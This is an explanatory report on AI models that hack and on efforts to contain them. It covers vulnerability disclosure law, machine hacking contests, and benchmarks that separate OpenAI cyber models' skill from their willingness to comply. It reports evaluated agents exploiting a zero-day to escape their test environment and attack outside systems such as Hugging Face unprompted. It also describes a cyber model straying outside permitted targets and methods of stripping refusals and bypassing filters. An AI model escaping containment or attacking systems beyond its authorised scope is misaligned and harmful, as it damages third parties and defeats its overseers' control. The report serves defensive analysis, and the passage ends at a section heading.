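# Training AI models to hack, and keeping such models contained

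## What it means for an AI model to hack

An AI model hacks when it finds a flaw in a computer system and uses it to do something the system should not allow. Security professionals do the same work, usually so that the system's owner can fix the flaw before a criminal finds it. AI companies have deliberately trained some models to hack, and other models became good at it without such training. Thieves and spies can use the skill as readily as defenders can, so developers and governments try to keep these models within the places and uses that the developer has approved, an effort called containment.

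In this field, "hacker" does not mean "criminal". *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) gives the example of a researcher known as Loki, who broke into up-to-date versions of three major web browsers at a 2016 contest. Loki earned $145,000 and reported the flaws to the browsers' makers, who issued updates to millions of people.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

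Take an invented case. A small hotel runs a booking website on software that it bought from a company with several hundred other hotels as customers. The software checks that a visitor has logged in before it displays a booking, but it does not check that the booking belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an account could read a stranger's name, address and travel dates. This is a vulnerability: a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It is also a zero-day, which means that the software's maker does not yet know about it or has not yet fixed it. (Usage varies a little. In NIST's *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, the term covers only attacks on previously unknown flaws.)

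The hotel hires a tester, Mara, to attack its website and report what she finds. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Mara's contract sets the authorised scope of her work, which includes testing the booking site with two dummy guest accounts and excludes the hotel's email, payment provider and staff.

Mara soon suspects a flaw in how the site displays bookings. To find out whether the hotel really has a problem, she logs in as one dummy guest and manages to open the other's booking. What she did is an exploit, a program or series of steps that makes use of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate abilities, and Epoch AI, a research group, points out that an attacker needs both.

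Mara stops there and opens no real guest's booking. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, recommends this restraint. It advises software makers to allow a wide range of tests but to limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm the flaw. It also suggests forbidding acts such as copying or deleting data and planting malicious software.

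Only the maker can repair the software for all its customers, so Mara, with the hotel's agreement, writes to the maker privately. This begins coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps the details private while the maker prepares a fix. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes an ideal sequence in which the maker verifies the report, acknowledges it quickly and gives a date for the fix, and the finder agrees to publish on that date. The finder may also test the fix before then. The waiting period is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by researchers at NIST. The maker answers Mara within two days and has a repair ready in seven weeks. Mara confirms that it works, and both sides publish the details with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed vulnerability.

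The arrangement rests on the assumption that vulnerabilities are hard to find, so nobody else is likely to discover the same flaw while it is kept secret. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. A tool that made vulnerabilities easier to find would make the wait for a fix more dangerous. The danger continues after a fix is published, because each hotel still has to install it. In large organisations, a fix for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, and by then anyone can read about the flaw.

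### Why permission decides whether it is a crime

Until they report a flaw, security researchers can do the same work as attackers. Lbath and colleagues divide vulnerability research into four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. They judge that only patching is mainly defensive, while attackers and defenders can both use the other three.

Whether hacking is legal therefore depends on permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they have. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if it was for financial gain. Intentional damage can bring ten years, or a life sentence if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Victims can also sue in some circumstances. Mara was performing a service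 under contract, but opening a stranger's booking without one could have made her a defendant.

Much useful research happens without a contract, and the law protects it less. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this as testing designed to avoid harm, with results used mainly to make devices or services safer. Finding flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the finder calls it research. The policy applies only to prosecutors and does not change the statute, which still allows private lawsuits. CISA and its partners therefore advise software makers to publish a "safe harbor" promise to treat anyone who follows their testing rules as authorised.

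Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* aims to secure computers against "unauthorised access or modification". In May 2026 the government was planning a very narrow legal defence for researchers. People briefed on the plan told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that it would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems by accredited British nationals, of whom there were about 300. Researchers would have to run the tests in person and stop once they identified a flaw, before proving it. The plan did not address whether tests by an AI system would count.

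### Agents, training and refusals

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The model reads a goal and writes a command, other software runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Lbath and colleagues use "agent" only for a system that plans and runs the task itself, and they grade autonomy by what remains for a human to do. An AI system that suggested tests for Mara to run would be an assistant. If she could point it at the booking site and have a finished result by morning, it would be near the top of their scale. A system at the very top also chooses which sites to examine.

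A model's abilities depend on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of material, which shifts it towards a particular subject or manner. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits work with a checkable outcome, which includes much of computing, since a program either passes its tests or fails them.

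Training also produces refusals, a model's habit of declining requests. Further training can weaken this habit because it is in the weights. A system-level safeguard is separate software, such as a filter or monitor, that can block a request or an answer regardless of what the model would do. The developer can adjust it without changing the model. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards this way for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026 to selected organisations only. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model, the filters separate high-risk requests, such as developing exploits, from requests that are more often harmless, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The filters blocked nothing in the limited release because Anthropic trusted the users. The company planned to block most high-risk requests to later models on general release.

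### Two contests for machines

Automated systems were hacking before language models could. In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA (2016) describes the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, as the first all-machine hacking tournament. Seven systems competed without human help. The organisers gave them specially written programs with hidden flaws, and each system had to find the flaws, patch its own copies within seconds and exploit its rivals' copies. A system lost points if its patch broke the program or slowed it down. Brumley, whose company ForAllSecure built the winning system, recalls that a patch with more than 5% overhead could be worse than leaving the buggy program alone. The organisers also gave every patch to the other teams, who could copy it or look for a way around it. The contest ran for more than 95 rounds.

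ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, won $2 million and an invitation to play against people in the contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, predicted that any finish except last would be "shocking". Mayhem finished last of 15, with 72,047 points against 113,555 for the winners, although the human team just above it was only 1,321 points ahead. Mayhem fed programs huge numbers of varied inputs and calculated which inputs would lead to which parts of the code. Brumley, who also mentored the winning human team, thought the machine precise and tireless. Its weakness was that it could look only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to find.

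The task in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, was closer to Mara's job. The systems had to find flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, then prove that the flaws existed and repair them. The systems did not attack one another. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, adds that the scoring rewarded speed and accuracy and that the rules prohibited human interaction. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits to use their language models.

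DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists together searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They found 86% of the flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older accounts give lower percentages. The average cost was about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million.

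Planted flaws are a somewhat artificial test, and Lbath and colleagues count results on them as benchmark results, not as evidence about real software. But the finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Models have improved quickly since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, whereas Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks. By October 2026, according to evidence Lbath and colleagues collected, even open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, could find and prove real vulnerabilities unaided, and their reports held up about as often as an expert's.

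### How a model comes to hack

A developer can train a model specifically for security work, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its general model GPT-5.4 for additional security skills to make GPT-5.4-Cyber. The skill can also be a by-product of other training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its ability grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This is plausible because a system that can follow unfamiliar code well enough to repair it can often also see how it breaks.

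The remaining route is to remove a model's refusals, which makes available whatever hacking skill the model already had without adding any. A weak model therefore remains a weak hacker, but removing refusals may greatly change what a strong model will do. Developers sometimes do this for users they have checked. OpenAI, for example, lowered the "refusal boundary" of GPT-5.4-Cyber in the same step that added skill. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can try to remove its refusals without anyone's permission.

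The routes often combine. A developer can choose not to train a model on security tasks, but it is harder to avoid the hacking ability that comes as a by-product of coding ability, because customers want models that can code.

### What can escape

Suppose the hotel replaces Mara with an AI agent rented from a developer. Containment can fail in three ways. Someone might copy the model's weights from the developer's servers. Even if the weights stay there, the agent might continue from the booking site into the systems of the payment provider, which never agreed to a test. Or the agent might do exactly what its user asks, but the user is a thief who posed as a security tester and told it to attack someone else's hotel.

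An escape of the middle kind has already happened. According to Lbath and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. They then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directed the agents to these targets. Hugging Face independently confirmed the events. The weights had not leaked, and the people running the models were authorized to run them.

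A developer that notices in time can shut down a straying agent or close the thief's account, although it cannot undo harm already done. Copied weights are harder to deal with because whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and identity checks do not apply, and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

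## What deliberate training adds: more skill and fewer refusals

A cyber model is one that a developer has trained further for security work, which usually makes it refuse less than the general model it was built from. The extra training can change the model's skill, meaning what it can do, such as finding the flaw in the hotel's booking site and writing a working exploit. It can also change the model's willingness, meaning what it agrees to do. A developer can change both in a single round of training, so an outsider who sees only the finished model can easily mistake one for the other.

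Suppose Mara asks two models for an exploit that would confirm her suspicion about the booking site. The general model declines, and the cyber model writes one that works. The cyber model is more useful to her, but she can't tell whether it is more skilled at hacking, because the general model might have written the same exploit if it had tried. To distinguish skill from willingness, she would need to compare the models on a task they both attempt and separately count how often each one declines.

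If the training mostly adds skill, a developer can withhold the most dangerous ability by withholding the cyber model. If it mostly removes refusals, the general model that the developer sells to the public already has most of that ability, and only its refusals and the filters around it keep it from helping criminals.

### Practice on contest puzzles

Companies seldom publish how they train their strongest models to hack, but researchers have described the same kind of training on a small scale. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, on which human hackers have long practised. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, website or encrypted message. A player who exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it as proof.

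The researchers, from Monash University and Amazon, took 658 puzzles from a teaching archive at Arizona State University. The puzzles came from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. More than a third were about encryption. Most of the others required the player to take control of a flawed program or work out what a compiled program does. Only 21 involved websites like the hotel's.

Software can mark an attempt by comparing the text a model submits with the correct flag, so no expert has to judge it. Zhuo and colleagues recorded existing open-weight models trying the puzzles in isolated environments. They kept 486 attempts that ended with the correct flag, covering 274 of the puzzles, and fine-tuned three sizes of another open-weight model, Qwen3, on those records.

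They then tested the models on 323 puzzles from other collections. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, solved 22.0% (about 71 puzzles) before the training and 31.9% (about 103) after it. Half of the additional puzzles it solved were written for high-school students. On 40 puzzles from professional contests, its score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, a large proportional gain but only five more puzzles. The two smaller models each gained 5.6 percentage points overall.

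An earlier project called Cyber-Zero, with the same lead researcher, had fine-tuned the same models on 9,464 examples, and its largest model reached 33.4%. A language model had generated those examples without a working puzzle to run them against, so nobody could easily confirm that their steps would succeed. CTF-Dojo came within 1.5 points of that score with about a twentieth of the examples. Zhuo and colleagues credit this result to checking their examples, and they found that scores were still rising almost in a straight line as they added more. They also acknowledge that their method lowers the technical barrier to training hacking agents and that attackers could misuse it.

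The gain in this experiment probably came almost entirely from more skill rather than fewer refusals. Counting captured flags doesn't distinguish failures from refusals, but refusals were probably rare because contest puzzles are plainly practice. A few hundred good examples helped a modest model considerably but still left it behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger general model from early 2025 that solved 39.0% of the same puzzles without this training.

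### What OpenAI trained its four cyber models to do

OpenAI released four cyber models between April and November 2026, each a version of one of its general models. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was more skilled than the general model and refused fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) highlights one of the model's new abilities, binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from the compiled code that a computer runs, without the source code. Defenders often need to do this because criminals do not usually supply the source code of their malicious software.

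By lowering the refusal boundary, OpenAI partly reversed its earlier work. Starting with GPT-5.2, it had trained its general models to handle security requests more cautiously, and it added further safeguards in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Any gap in willingness between a cyber model and a general model therefore arises both because OpenAI made the cyber model more permissive and because it made the general model more careful. The April announcement gave no test scores, so outsiders could not tell how much the training had also improved the model's skill.

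GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released as a limited preview on 7 May, is the clearest case of a change in willingness. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and warned that it might not score higher on every test. The company advised most defenders to use GPT-5.5 itself, with filters adjusted for users it had vetted. With those filters, GPT-5.5 could review the booking software's code for Mara or help her confirm that the maker's patch worked. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs like attacking the live booking site, because testers who tried such work with GPT-5.5 still met refusals.

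A full version followed in June, and this one did score higher than GPT-5.5 on three tests, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Its largest lead was on ExploitGym, where an agent receives a known vulnerability and has to build a working exploit for it.

In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) again gives two aims. OpenAI wanted the model to be better at specialised tasks, such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains, in which each exploit opens the way to the next, and to refuse fewer of certain risky requests that both attackers and defenders make. Defenders had been asking for fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were facing high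 refusal rates across the leading models, as developers tried to balance defenders' needs against the risk of misuse.

The November model, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that looks for vulnerabilities and confirms that an attacker could use them, with the new aim of staying within the limits the researcher sets. In OpenAI's tests, it strayed outside the permitted targets less often than its predecessor. A developer that reduces refusals for one kind of request may therefore want more restraint elsewhere. For example, a useful cyber model should agree to write an exploit for Mara's dummy accounts but still leave the payment provider alone.

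### How often each model agrees

In August OpenAI directly measured how willing its models were to carry out requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as building exploit chains, getting past logins and gaining more control over a computer than one's account allows. Its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate is the share of these requests that a model completes. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. OpenAI also tested the version of Sol that it offers to approved defenders, which runs without system-level safeguards, and that version completed 2.0%.

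Removing the filters let through only one more request in 200, which suggests that nearly all the refusals came from Sol itself. OpenAI says it trained a separate model because, even without the filters, Sol would still refuse requests such as testing systems in live use.

A filter and a model's own refusals can stop the same request, in which case removing the filter alone changes nothing. The filters may therefore do more than this test shows, and the same filter could block many requests to a model as willing as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also built the test to measure the fall in refusals and filled it with advanced, risky work, so the 2.0% does not show how Sol treats security questions in general. The company recommends Sol without the filters as the starting point for most defenders, including those who look for vulnerabilities or analyse malicious software.

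A high completion rate also doesn't imply a high success rate. OpenAI describes the test as a measure of how often models will respond, and doesn't mention checking whether the resulting exploits worked. A weak model with no refusals could score 100%. The 93-point gap between GPT-5.6-Cyber and unfiltered Sol is therefore evidence about their willingness to respond, but almost none about which is the better hacker.

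GPT-5.5-Cyber's 57.3% is low for a model that was originally meant to be more permissive. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI that it kept refusing them. If a job took five such requests and each answer were independent of the others, GPT-5.5-Cyber would get through all five without a refusal about 6% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 77% of the time. Real refusals are probably not independent, since a model that has agreed to begin a job may be more likely to continue it, and the true difference would then be smaller. Still, a single refusal can stop a long job partway through, and the user may conclude that the agent lacks the skill to finish.

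One early customer credited both greater skill and fewer refusals. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish some work that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of on-and-off attempts. He thought the model reasoned more accurately about what makes an exploit work and kept better track of complicated situations, and he said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI chose the customer and published the quotation, and nobody ran the same work through an equally willing version of Sol, so his account doesn't show how much each change contributed.

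### How well each model performs

The August announcement also compared the models on four tests of skill, and the general model was competitive. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test closer to real research. In that second test, OpenAI gave each model the current release of an open-source project and had it look for unreported flaws, demonstrate the most serious consequence it could, and write up its findings. OpenAI scored the severity of the flaws, the quality of the write-up and whether the model had judged the severity correctly. Accurate severity judgments help a software maker with a long queue of reports decide which flaw to repair first.

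Sol did best on the other two. In one, an agent searched a project that contained at least one known vulnerability, and it earned points for serious flaws, a working demonstration and a good report. Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI believes that GPT-5.6-Cyber lost ground because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. If so, it fell behind more in explaining flaws than in finding them. Explanations still matter, because a software maker who cannot understand a report will be slow to fix the flaw.

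The last test, ExploitBench, is harder than ExploitGym. The agent starts from a vulnerability in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, but it receives less information about the flaw, and more of the browser's defences are switched on. The standard version allows 300 turns, in each of which the model acts and reads the result. In that version, Sol scored highest and used less text to solve each task. The gap between Sol and the cyber model narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns, so some of the cyber model's disadvantage came from working more slowly.

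Sol came first on ExploitBench in OpenAI's controlled test, so it could develop exploits and didn't refuse all such work. Its completion rate was only 2.0% because it declined nearly all of the requests in the completion test. For this pair of models, the extra training greatly increased willingness to comply but had a mixed effect on skill.

All the August results come from OpenAI. The completion test, the search for unreported flaws and the report-writing test are internal evaluations, so other laboratories cannot readily repeat them. OpenAI used its own implementations of ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Its ExploitGym version was new in August, so the June scores should not be compared with later ones. When OpenAI ran both GPT-5.5-Cyber and its successor on the new version, the successor scored higher, although its published score of 32.1% in November is lower than the 39.5% published for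 GPT-5.5-Cyber in June.

Comparing a cyber model with its own general model on the same version of a test is safer. The table lists the pairs with published figures. Neowin reported the June scores. Most of the November scores appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of GPT-6 Cyber.

| Test | General model | Cyber model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
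| Agreeing to advanced requests (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol, unfiltered: 2.0% | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 95.0% | 93.0 points |
| CyberGym (June) | GPT-5.5: 81.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | 3.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro (June) | GPT-5.5: 63.1% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | 6.7 points |
| ExploitGym, earlier version (June) | GPT-5.5: 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | 13.55 points |
| ExploitGym, new version (November) | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 points |
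| Flaws in web applications, without source code (November) | GPT-6 Astra: 32.0% | GPT-6 Cyber: 40.3% | 8.3 points |

The cyber model leads in every row, but its leads on tests of skill are between 4 and 14 points. Even these may overstate the gain in skill, because a general model fails any exploit task it refuses. GPT-5.5-Cyber's largest lead in June was on ExploitGym, which consists of the kind of work that general models are most likely to refuse. Longer reasoning may also contribute to the leads. OpenAI noted in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber tended to reason at greater length than Sol, and a model that reasons longer may solve more problems without having learned anything new about security.

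OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Cyber was a 51% improvement on ExploitGym over the previous cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, from 32.1% to 48.5%. GPT-6 Astra, a general model without the special training, had already reached 42.4%, and GPT-6 Cyber improved on that by 14%. Anyone using Astra could therefore get 10.3 of the 16.4 points between the two cyber models, provided that it did not refuse the work.

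The web application test is the closest in the table to Mara's job, since she also has to examine a website without seeing its code. GPT-6 Cyber found about a quarter more of the flaws than Astra did. That would be a good reason for a tester to prefer the cyber model even if both were equally willing to help.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator, the AI security laboratory Irregular, judged the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. That exception could be important because real intrusions are usually long tasks of this kind. A single refusal also does the most damage on such tasks, so it is hardest there to tell whether a model did better because it was more skilled or because it refused less. Neither model got past the fully hardened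 targets in a set of challenges that OpenAI made.

OpenAI's risk ratings point to the same conclusion. The company promises stronger protections when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. The highest threshold for hacking is Critical, and the one below it is High. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, explaining that the cyber model's gains on the tasks it had trained for were too small to reach Critical. It rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The special training did not move a model up a level in either generation, but the change from Sol to Astra did.

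Broad ratings and average scores can hide important gains. A cyber model that finds one serious flaw that the general model misses may be very valuable to a defender or a thief, even if the two models' scores are close. CTF-Dojo also shows that focused training can add real skill, particularly when the starting model has little. But the evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that a cyber model's main advantage on high-risk requests is its willingness to attempt them.

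That leaves general models with much of the ability that developers want to contain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Irregular also tested the two general models on 226 challenges based on real systems. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December, after AISI switched off their cyber safeguards for the test, two general models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

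## Hacking skill that arrives with general ability

A programmer fixing a bug has to work out what the code does and compare that with what it was meant to do. Mara makes a similar comparison when she tests the booking site, but she looks for differences that a stranger could exploit. A model that gets better at understanding programs therefore also gets better at spotting vulnerabilities, whether or not its developer wanted that.

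The ability to plan and work independently also helps a model hack. An exploit, like a large change to a piece of software, may need several steps that work only in the right order. A model that can work alone for hours can try an idea, read the error message and try again many times.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put Mythos Preview in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code for possible vulnerabilities, ran the program to test them, and repeated this until it either reported a vulnerability or had found none to report. A coding agent looks for ordinary bugs in much the same way.

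### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model. Carlini and colleagues write that the company "did not explicitly train" it to hack, and that its hacking abilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They say the same improvements also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities.

This statement is narrower than the one in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Training could include many such tasks without anyone making hacking a goal, and the public internet contains a lot of writing about vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's main safety document for the model, describes the training data only broadly, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by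 other models, so outsiders can't tell how much of it concerned security.

Anthropic had also given an earlier general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, some deliberate security training. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) calls Claude's hacking ability up to then a by-product of developing useful assistants. The company did not want defenders to depend on by-products, so a small team worked on making Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities. The model matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, the company's leading model two months earlier, at finding flaws in code, and it cost less to run. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5% of the software projects, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. With 30 attempts at each project, it found them in more than 33%. Some of the gain over Sonnet 4 probably came from general progress between the two models.

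The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Yet Mythos Preview later improved most at exploitation, which makes Anthropic's account more believable. Its skill at finding flaws may be partly deliberate if its training inherited anything from the Sonnet work. Its skill at exploiting them looks like a by-product, although the only direct evidence for this is Anthropic's own statement.

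### What the model could do

Older tests could no longer measure the limits of Mythos Preview. It solved all 35 of the contest puzzles that Anthropic gave it from the Cybench collection, on all ten tries. Anthropic therefore relied more on tests with real software.

One of these tests used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed them in a newer version. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that separates a website's code from the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic repeated the test without them.

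Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points to the code and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

A model may do well on known flaws because it remembers them from its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore also looked for zero-days, which it can't have memorised. They report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

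Anthropic believed it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. It hired outside experts to review 198 of the reports, and in 89% of cases they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. But when Carlini and colleagues wrote, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so the company kept nearly all the details secret and few people could check its claim.

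Users did not need to be experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

The model also had limits. It found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. Outside testers reported that it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it could handle only small, poorly defended networks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that AISI tested the model in April 2026 and found it could not reliably attack hardened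 networks on its own.

Epoch AI compared Anthropic's claims with public evidence in June 2026. It combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is wide, from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general model, was two or three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted defenders, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Earlier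 general models may therefore already have been good at finding vulnerabilities. If so, a developer that withheld Mythos Preview would be restricting access to its skill at exploiting vulnerabilities more than its skill at finding them.

### Whether restricting cyber models is enough

If hacking skill comes with general ability, a developer that restricts only its cyber models may be guarding the wrong thing. The argument goes as follows:

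1. General progress in coding, reasoning and independent work brings hacking skill with it.
2. Developers sell their general models widely.
3. Some buyers can use that skill for attacks.
4. Therefore, restricting cyber models alone cannot contain the skill.

AI models have become better at hacking as their general ability has grown. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an overview of AI and national cyber security, cites a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a realistic simulated attack on a company. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in the attack to completing more than half of it.

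The link is looser for individual models and tasks. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a Meta model built for coding was no better at hacking than other open models, and sometimes worse. The testers did not fine-tune it for attacks, and doing so might have revealed more skill. A model can also have considerable hacking ability without beating its peers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes uneven progress. Models that do well when they can read a program's source code don't reliably do as well when they can't, and attackers often have to work without it.

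Developers might be able to weaken the link between general ability and hacking skill. While training Opus 4.7, a general model released shortly after Mythos Preview, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce its hacking abilities more than its other skills. Opus 4.7 is a weaker hacker than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable overall, so that comparison doesn't show how well the efforts worked.

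A developer could also leave material about attacks out of the training data, but a model may acquire the skill indirectly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes company research on distillation, in which a model trained on another model's answers could help with hacking even when those answers contained little about it. If hacking skill depends this much on general reasoning, a developer may find it hard to remove the skill without damaging the reasoning.

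Developers usually sell general models widely, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. The company's formal safety policy did not require this. A developer can therefore restrict a general model as tightly as a cyber model, but it then gives up sales to everyone who wants the model for unrelated work, and a competitor may sell something similar.

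Within about five months of restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic was selling a model with comparable hacking skill, with filters to limit its use. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 equalled or exceeded the security performance of Mythos 5, which had modestly improved on Mythos Preview. Fable is Anthropic's line of top models for the general public, and it has stronger safeguards against hacking.

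Special training could still make cyber models worth restricting if it made the strongest models much better at hacking. It can certainly help models that start out weaker. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes OpenAegis, an open-weight model that researchers trained on material from real vulnerabilities. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, and OpenAegis succeeded 58.1% of the time with a one-hour limit. Mythos Preview scored 83% under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but a strong general model seems to have stayed well ahead of a smaller specialist.

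Irregular found that GPT-6 Cyber did better than GPT-6 Astra on long tasks, which is the best evidence that special training improves hacking skill among the strongest models. Restricting the cyber model may therefore deny attackers a useful advantage, though they could still get most of the skill from the general model if it complied with their requests.

Safeguards are supposed to prevent that, and they seem to stop many users. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers it caught were using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is consistent with Fable's stronger safeguards working, but most people had no access to Mythos, and a company can count only the misuse it detects.

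Safeguards also differ between developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker refused by one company's model can try another's, so the risk depends more on the least protected capable model than on the average one.

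### What attackers have done with general models

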